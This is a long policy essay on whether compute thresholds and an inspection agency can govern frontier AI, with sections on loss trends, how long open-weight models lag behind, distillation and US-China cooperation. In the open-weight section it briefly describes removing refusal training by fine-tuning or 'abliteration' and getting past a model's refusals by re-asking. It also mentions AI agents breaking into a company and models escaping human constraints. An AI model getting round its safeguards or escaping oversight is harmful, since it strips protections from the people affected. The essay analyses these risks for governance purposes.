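The yearly gain may be growing. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models to support a proposal to use loss as a limit on development. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

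More compute could explain part of this, but probably not all. With the exponent from the 2020 paper, lowering a loss of about 0.88 by 0.156 would take roughly fifty times as much compute, and OpenAI would have needed that increase within a year. This is only a rough guide, because the exponent depends on the text a model has to predict. The rest would have to come from better methods. If better methods doubled g from 6 to 12, a capability that took 32,000 H100s would take about 19 after three years.

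gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post. gw argues that OpenAI struggled for about two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, using chips it already had. In that case, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and the average rate over several years has changed much less. gw is not certain of this, but thinks METR should have presented it as the default explanation.

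The published figures cannot answer this question, because they don't include the compute behind each model. The steep line also covers less than a year. Anthropic's unreleased model from November also shows a large fall in loss, according to 机器之心, so the change is a little less likely to be unique to OpenAI. But the two companies measure loss on different code, so only the direction and steepness of the trends are comparable. An agency with access to training records could work out how much of each fall came from compute, and therefore how often to revise its threshold.

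### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Loss and compute also miss much of what happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Since about 2024, developers have used this to teach models to reason at length before they answer. The first such models improved greatly with very little extra compute. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. That was 5% of the chip time for V3.

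Kaplan's figures for other companies' models, given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), clearly show the gap between loss and capability. The last column is Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. On Epoch AI's scale, a gap of about that size is more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, has a better loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. oaoage reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

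Reinforcement learning counts towards a training compute threshold, and as developers use more compute for it, some of the old relationship between compute and capability may return. But a new training stage that uses little compute can raise capability abruptly after a regulator has set the threshold. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 onwards as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models.

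In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. This would be mildly good news for anyone trying to set a threshold, because a method that each company can adopt only once doesn't keep accelerating progress. But it would also mean that companies that haven't fully adopted it could still jump ahead without a much larger training run.

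Reasoning at length adds a further complication, because the same model is in practice more capable for a user who pays for more computation. Suppose a model with a trillion weights generates a million tokens of reasoning before answering. By the rule of thumb for inference, this takes 2 × 10^18 operations, or about an hour and a half on one H100. That is a tiny fraction of the computation in a training run, but it may be enough to solve a hard problem that the model would otherwise fail.

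The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rule based only on training compute loses much of its point if developers improve their systems mainly by letting them compute for longer when in use. But he noted that this shift would also make stolen or openly published weights less useful, because anyone who obtained them would still have to pay for the computation. A government that controls large numbers of chips could then limit how many copies of a powerful system run at once, even after losing control of the weights. That advantage may not last long for any given task, because Roodman and Bye found that running costs are falling fast.

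Longer reasoning also complicates the sixfold estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores that reasoning models achieved with long thinking times. Their equation includes only training compute, so it attributes the whole improvement to better training methods. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from extra compute at inference. METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

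Some of these difficulties were visible before the first reasoning model came out. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. She gave the example of Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models had overtaken within a year. Epoch AI's index is consistent with this, although the margins of error are wide: Llama 3-8B scores 117 and Falcon 180B scores 111, and the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also pointed to gains from techniques that developers apply after training or during use. Her employer sold smaller models than the leaders and stood to benefit if regulators looked elsewhere, but later events have mostly supported her on this question.

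### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the largest training runs deserve the most attention. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the leaders, can reach a higher level on their existing budget (the performance effect).

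Suppose the leader trains with 10^26 operations and a follower with 10^24. A sixfold improvement in methods benefits both, so the leader keeps its hundredfold advantage. If the follower's budget never grows, it will reach the leader's starting point in 2.6 years if methods improve sixfold a year, or 4.2 years if they improve threefold. If both budgets grow at the same rate, the follower will get there sooner. By Anson Ho and colleagues' figures, a hundredfold advantage in compute is worth 0.77 units of capability, or about 1.4 years of progress at the frontier.

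Developers with the most compute would therefore usually discover a new danger first. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that these developers should test their models carefully and share what they learn, and that governments should use the lead time to prepare defences. This is a good argument for an agency that watches the leaders. It holds even if the relationship between compute and capability isn't fixed, as long as more compute gives an advantage to a developer with equally good methods. McCandlish has doubts about thresholds but agrees that compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

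For a harm that requires a fixed level of capability, such as help with a known pathogen, the leading developer's advantage provides only a period of warning. That period ends when the access effect lets other developers reach the same capability.

The warning may be longer than the sixfold figure implies, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure their effects, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, whose advantage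 over the design it replaced grows with scale. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

This matters for the worked example, which applies a gain measured at the frontier to ever smaller runs. Suppose methods improve sixfold in the first year, but a latecomer working at a smaller scale gains only fourfold in the second and threefold in the third. The total gain is 72-fold instead of 216-fold, and the project needs about 450 H100s instead of 150. That makes it easier to detect, though 450 chips are still very hard to find. The runs in the example are also far larger than those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so the methods may lose less of their benefit there than the experiments suggest.

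Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asked how much this effect distorts companies' own measurements of efficiency gains, as part of a wider question about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the older methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, efficiency appears to have risen just over threefold. If the company instead tries the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, which is only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small when companies compare models only a few months apart, because their budgets haven't grown much in between. The distortion is larger for a regulator tracking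 a capability as the compute needed to reach it falls by several factors of ten.

Both measurements would be useful to an agency. The first shows how fast the frontier is moving. The second is closer to what a small, undeclared project could achieve, and companies have little reason to publish it unless someone asks.

### The cost of a lower threshold

The obvious remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier developers, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead, IT之家 reports. Some newer proposals, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would set the threshold much lower.

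A single tenfold cut to the compute threshold seems manageable. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, it would give an agency about three times as many models to deal with, many of them from developers it already knew. But the rule would be as far behind as it was before the cut after only about 15 months if g = 6, or just over two years if g = 3.

Keeping up with the faster rate for three years would mean lowering the threshold to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Universities, start-ups and many ordinary companies could cross it, and most of them would be doing nothing dangerous. The rule would also be very hard to enforce against anyone who wanted to hide. If 30,000 H100s were missing, 2,200 random checks would probably reveal it, but if only 150 were missing, it would take about 440,000.

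Hooker suggested a threshold that moves with the field, for example by covering the models that used the most compute in a given year. This keeps the number of covered developers small and requires no estimate of g. It suits an agency looking for new dangers, but by design it would exempt models with last year's frontier capabilities from inspection once enough developers had surpassed those capabilities.

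Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended a more modest use. They would treat a large training run as a reason to look more closely, and base decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself. Flagging a harmless model would then only delay its developer. Missing a dangerous one would be more serious, because a project below the threshold is never tested. McCandlish would have regulators consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs. Those criteria could cover an efficient developer whose compute stays below 10^25, but the regulator would first have to know about the developer, and could test the model only after it had been built.

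## How fast capabilities spread, and what open-weight release does to inspection

Testing a finished model helps most while its developer has the only copy and nobody else has built anything as good. The length of this period, called the diffusion lag, depends on who is catching up.

Rival laboratories need only weeks to match a new level of capability. Within about nine weeks in early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's capability index. Users of open-weight models have recently had to wait a few months for models of similar quality. People with modest hardware usually wait longer, because the capability also has to fit into a much smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The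 real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Most of the measurements concern published weights, which matter most to a government that fears criminals or terrorists.

### Estimates from 2024 to December 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on particular benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the resulting lag as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. TIME reported it as about a year, citing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

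Epoch AI later switched to its capability index. For each day in a period, it looks for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. It found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how "clearly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test favors open models, and requiring them to have the higher central score instead raises the lag from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November,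 scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter test.

Two government bodies tested GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM 5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), likewise judged the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. The center found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

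Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The most recent figure for hacking comes from Barry's test of GLM 5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The latest general figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American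 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Period or date | Measured by | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Separate benchmarks | 5–22 |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Capability index | 3 |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Capability index | 4 (6 by the stricter test) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
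| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Spatial reasoning | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Combined benchmarks | 3 |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release, compared with TIME's 16 months, and both can be right. TIME's figure is how long the world waited for an open model as good as GPT-4. Raschka's is shorter because, on his index, Llama had also caught up with GPT-4o, a better model that OpenAI had released 71 days earlier. An agency worried about one particular capability needs to know the waiting time, which can be much longer than Raschka's figure when open models improve in jumps. His figure also changes daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights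 on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing until a better open model comes out.

### What the benchmarks miss

Epoch AI thinks its own estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM 5.2 fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM 5.2 scored 91% and so did Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM 5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Zhipu had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 at this kind of work. (Part of the contrast may come from GPQA Diamond being too easy, since all the models CAISI tested scored above 90%.)

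Closed developers also hold some models back, as Anthropic did with its August model. Comparisons of public models leave these out, so they understate how far open-weight models lag behind the best model in existence.

Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to maximize their performance, and thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. CAISI found that GLM 5.2's mathematics scores dropped by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. Anyone who has the weights can also keep improving the model with further training and better tools, so it may later exceed its score at release.

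The same lag can have different consequences as models improve. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, not much less than R1, but by then models had become good enough that a three-month-old capability was worth a lot of money, and presumably more useful to criminals too.

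### Twelve lags to repair one flaw

All the estimates of the lag made since 2025 fall between two and ten months. Governments have never set up an inspection system anywhere near that fast. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and governments approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956. Comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, came only in the early 1970s. They relied heavily on what states declared, and after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. It took six more years to correct that weakness with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

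This comparison is a little unfair to an AI agency, which would not need a new treaty for every new model. If its founding treaty let technical staff change the thresholds and tests, the agency could respond within months. National governments already change rules this quickly under existing laws, and the American rule on rented chips took effect the same month officials announced it. Agreeing on the founding treaty is harder. If governments began negotiating when a dangerous capability first appeared, and took as long as they did on the IAEA's statute, they would finish nearly three years later. At the current pace, open-weight models would by then have had that capability for more than two years.

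Measurements so far give little sign that the lag will lengthen as models get more expensive, as defenders of the slow-spread premise might hope. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly in 2026, while AISI's range for hacking fell. Mozilla's figures imply that open models are closing the gap, because the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends this short seldom last.

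### What happens to an agency after release

An agency that registers training runs above 10^25 operations, inspects the data centres and tests the finished models may still miss a strong open model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek trained V3.2 with 4.2 × 10^24, both below the threshold, yet both models score within four points of GPT-5. If the agency does know about a model, it can inspect how the developer controls it before release, while only the developer holds the weights. The developer can then monitor what customers ask for, ban those who misuse the model, improve the safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model, and an inspector can check whether it does so.

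Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world have copies within hours. Nobody can recall those copies, and nobody can count them either, because a website's download figures do not include copies that people pass on or keep on private servers. The IAEA's accounts balance because a kilogram of uranium that leaves one place must turn up in another. But someone can copy a file and leave the original in place, so an inspector who found every original intact would learn nothing about how many other copies existed.

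Next, someone removes the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of this training are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Further training on a modest set of examples is often enough to remove the refusals. Another method, called abliteration, finds the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for another purpose.

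Often users don't need to remove a model's safeguards to get help with dangerous tasks. CAISI reported that GLM 5.2 never refused in ten tests of building attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again.

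Finally, the user runs the model. A model like Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them for each token. Processing 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for one attempt on its simulated network, takes about 6 × 10^18 operations by the usual rule of thumb. The agency's threshold is more than a million times higher. AISI put the price of such an attempt at about $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The user never carries out the kind of large training run that the agency was set up to inspect.

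Licences are a poor substitute for inspection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models, although the licence prohibited military use. Meta could not switch the models off, and it probably learned about the breach from public reports.

### Distillation and theft

Capabilities can also spread without the developer's consent. In distillation, one developer trains a model on the outputs of another model so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using about 800,000 worked answers from R1 to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes these smaller models as imitating R1's reasoning at a lower running cost.

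If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations for the largest of these models. A single server with eight H100s could finish in six days. No seriously proposed compute threshold would cover this, and the agency would see nothing unusual in the data centre.

A company can also try to distill a rival's closed model by paying for access and training on the answers. The rival can look for suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer uses, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but it can't stop selling answers altogether. A distilled model usually gains only some of the original's abilities. Even so, distillation may explain some of the short lags, and it makes the cost of the leader's training run a weaker barrier than Belfield assumes.

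Thieves could copy a closed model's weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and can be sent over a fast office connection in a little over two hours. The developer might not notice, and the agency's records would still list a single copy. The capability would spread to one more group if the thieves kept the weights secret, but posting them online would have the same effect as a deliberate release, without any safety testing for public release.

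An inspection agency could do a lot of good on security. Inspectors could check who can access model weights, how much data can leave the building, and whether anybody monitors the network connection. These checks work best when few developers have weights worth stealing, and they would not stop developers from releasing their own weights openly.

### Who publishes weights, and why

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues list start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and non-profit research institutes. In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face were based on Chinese models.

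Chinese developers publish their model weights mostly for commercial and professional reasons. Publishing a strong model earns its researchers a reputation abroad, and outsiders contribute improvements. Alibaba hopes that people who adopt its free models will rent its cloud servers. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud business, so they work with companies that do. Publishing weights also helps developers who are short of chips, because users supply the hardware. Competition is another reason. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models.

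The Chinese government has favoured open-source technology since at least 2017, and abroad it presents open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls. But the state's role is easy to exaggerate. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little direct government help, and received high-level political attention only after V3 had made it well known. Meinhardt and colleagues also think that a serious accident or security threat could lead Beijing to quickly restrict open releases.

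American companies publish weights too. Meta did so for years, Google publishes its Gemma models, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the larger one ranked below 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories on a popular leaderboard in December 2025.

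OpenAI's testing before that release is a useful precedent. Anyone could retrain gpt-oss, so its behaviour on the day of release would reveal little about the worst it could do after retraining. OpenAI therefore retrained the model as an attacker might, on biology and hacking tasks, with web browsing for the biology tasks, and measured how dangerous it became. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company's paper on these tests, reports that the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. The retrained model was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but did not substantially extend what they could do.

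An agency could require this kind of test from every developer, but it would have to be careful about the comparison with existing open models. If developers may publish any model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, ten releases can add up to a large increase in danger without any of them failing the test.

### How export rules treat open models

Export law has traditionally exempted published information, since a government gains little by licensing the export of something anyone can download. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule did the same. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption was sensible, because restricting a closed model achieves little when a better one is publicly available.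 But it meant that every strong open release, by any company in any country, would have reduced what the rule covered.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 have a similar gap. They list 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, but exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Officials can refuse even a simplified licence, so the draft could give Beijing a way to stop a release.

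According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends basic safety measures for both open and closed models, but acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly leave out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

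An agency that took over the existing export rules would control model weights only until someone published them, because the rules exempt published weights. Governments wrote these exemptions deliberately, for what they thought were good reasons.

### The case for openness

A hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers without sending anyone's data abroad, and the supplier can't then raise the price, change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also cites farmers in East Africa who can diagnose a diseased cassava plant on a phone with no signal. A company selling access to a single large model might never have served either group.

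Open-weight release also limits the power of a few companies. If only three or four American firms controlled the best AI, they could decide which countries and competitors to serve and which opinions to allow. An open model a few months behind gives everyone else an alternative. This matters most to countries that will never train a frontier model themselves, and an international agency would probably need their votes.

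A model is easier to inspect when its weights are published. CAISI downloaded GLM 5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without asking Zhipu for access or relying on what the company reported. No American agency could have expected to do that with a closed Chinese model. Some safety research also requires the weights, including part of AISI's work on seeing what a model is doing internally. After release, nobody can supervise the model's users, but thousands of independent researchers can look for its faults.

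Defenders use open models as well. Hugging Face used the open model GLM 5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who says this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

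The past few months have partly tested the risks of open-weight release. In early October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally favours them, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos in April. Many people had described Mythos as a dangerous hacking tool. Lambert thought GLM 5.3 had since reached a similar level, and its weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

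A wave of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", came later that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous, and no longer felt sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works, which is still far from the disaster some had predicted. The wave is hard to interpret because defenders who use AI to find and fix flaws will report more of them, and attackers will also exploit more.

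Lambert's evidence is reassuring about hacking, where defenders can repair the target. It is much less reassuring about biology, because people can't patch their immune systems and a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for the great majority of models, which can't do anything catastrophic, and weakens as a model comes closer to being able to cause harm that nobody can repair.

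### Using the months before release

The strongest models have so far been closed, and they may stay that way. Alibaba publishes many of its models but sells its large Qwen3-Max only as an online service. As training gets more expensive, other companies may also decide that their best models are too valuable to give away. That would preserve the warning period that Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted governments to use.

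AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who have early access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get something similar for free. Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how long each step takes. Suppose it takes two months to get the model to the people who maintain important software, one month to find and fix the flaws, and three months for most users to install the updates. That is six months even if nothing goes wrong. A browser that updates itself will be safe well before then, but a water company with 20-year-old control equipment may take longer.

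*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 worked out its Firefox attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. Publishing a fix before it reaches users can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers, and defenders may have days rather than months to deliver it. An agency could help by giving maintainers early access to new models and getting them to deliver fixes faster. This would require the cooperation of the leading developers but no inspection powers.

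Chips still limit how people can use a model after its weights are released. A trillion-weight model needs about a terabyte of memory, roughly what a server with eight H200s has, and few people own such a server. A government that wanted to run a hundred thousand copies for automated research or mass surveillance would need a large data centre, which an agency could find. But the limit is weak for harms that need only one copy. A criminal can rent a server under a false name, and if Epoch AI's estimate for gaming cards still holds, a smaller model will do the same work on a home computer within about a year.

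Staged release is meant to keep most of the benefits of openness while reducing the risk. A developer could first offer a model only through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers and companies, and publish them after several months without serious problems. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers like these, with more or less openness depending on the evidence of safety. Each stage would also add to the lag, giving defenders more time.

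The developer has to accept the delay, but its competitors may not. Özcan and colleagues note that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish such a model with very little testing. If Zhipu waited six months and Moonshot did not, Zhipu would lose customers and the world would gain almost no time. Even if all American developers agreed to staged release, the lag would still depend on the Chinese laboratories, whose best open model is currently about three months ahead of the best American one.

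## Would the United States and China both join?

The best open models come from Chinese laboratories and the best closed ones from American companies, so an agency that lacked either country would miss one of these groups. Proposals that need both countries usually expect them to join eventually. But joining can mean anything from sending a diplomat to a meeting to shutting down a training run, and a government that attends meetings may never agree to a shutdown.

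### Five grades of participation

The table runs from the least demanding kind of participation to the most demanding, with an example of each from arms control.

| Grade | What each government would do | Body that depends on it | Counterpart in arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Send officials to discuss risks | Scientific panel | US–Soviet hotline, 1963 |
| Incident reports | Warn the other promptly of serious accidents | Any body that issues warnings | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 |
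| Common tests | Test models by the same methods and accept the results | Standards agency | Joint measurement of two nuclear tests, 1988 |
| Inspectors | Let outsiders into data centres and laboratories | Inspection agency | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |
| Limits | Cap or forbid some training at home | Joint laboratory with a monopoly | Strategic arms agreement (SALT I), 1972 |

The dates in the last column are out of order because the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launcher numbers 15 years before they agreed to admit each other's inspectors. They could do this because satellites could count missile silos. Satellites can count large data centres too, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. Limits on training would therefore need inspectors, or remote checks that do the same job, which is why limits come last for AI.

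A government can also sign a treaty without ratifying it. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The US Senate rejected it three years later, China has not ratified it either, and it can't take effect unless both do. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and have detected North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agency could likewise do useful technical work before its two most important members joined, but that might take decades.

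### Shared danger and the Cold War precedent

Most proposals appeal to a shared danger. If an AI system escaped control or helped someone start an epidemic, Americans and Chinese would both suffer, so both governments should want to prevent it. Sarah Kreps, who worked with Trager on his certification plan, agrees that they share this interest but doubts that it is enough. She says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

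Some invented numbers make her point clearer. Suppose a disaster would cost a country 100 units, and an agreement that both sides kept would cut its probability from 3% to 1%, a benefit worth 2 units. If the rival secretly cheats, the country gets no extra safety and loses 6 units by falling behind. If the probability of secret cheating is q, signing is worth 2(1 − q) − 6q, or 2 − 8q, so the government should sign if it thinks q is below 25%. If it instead thinks the danger is a tenth as likely, and expects the agreement to cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.1%, it should sign only if it thinks q is below about 3%.

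Two governments can face the same danger and still disagree about signing if one thinks disaster is less likely than the other does. Verification also matters, because an agency that can't find developers or count chips will have a harder time persuading either country to join.

In September 2026 neither government seemed to believe the warnings. Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to benefit the United States. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

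Chinese official language has since moved closer to the premise. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The journal would probably not have printed this if the party's leadership still regarded such fears as an American trick, though the essay does not establish China's negotiating position.

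The other common reason for optimism is that bitter rivals agreed to restrain a dangerous technology during the Cold War. The IAEA was one result, but its strictest rules never applied to the superpowers, so it is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States, Russia and China, admit inspectors only to civilian facilities that they choose to offer. A frontier AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, where most of the developers are.

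Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were slow to include inspection. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union would accept about three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and did not ban underground tests. Inspectors first entered missile plants about 25 years later, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

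The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, and defenders of an agency could emphasize it more. China and the United States both ratified it in April 1997, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both countries. But Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The larger difference with AI is that by the 1990s neither government expected chemical weapons to decide a war, whereas Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

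### Declarations and talks before 2026

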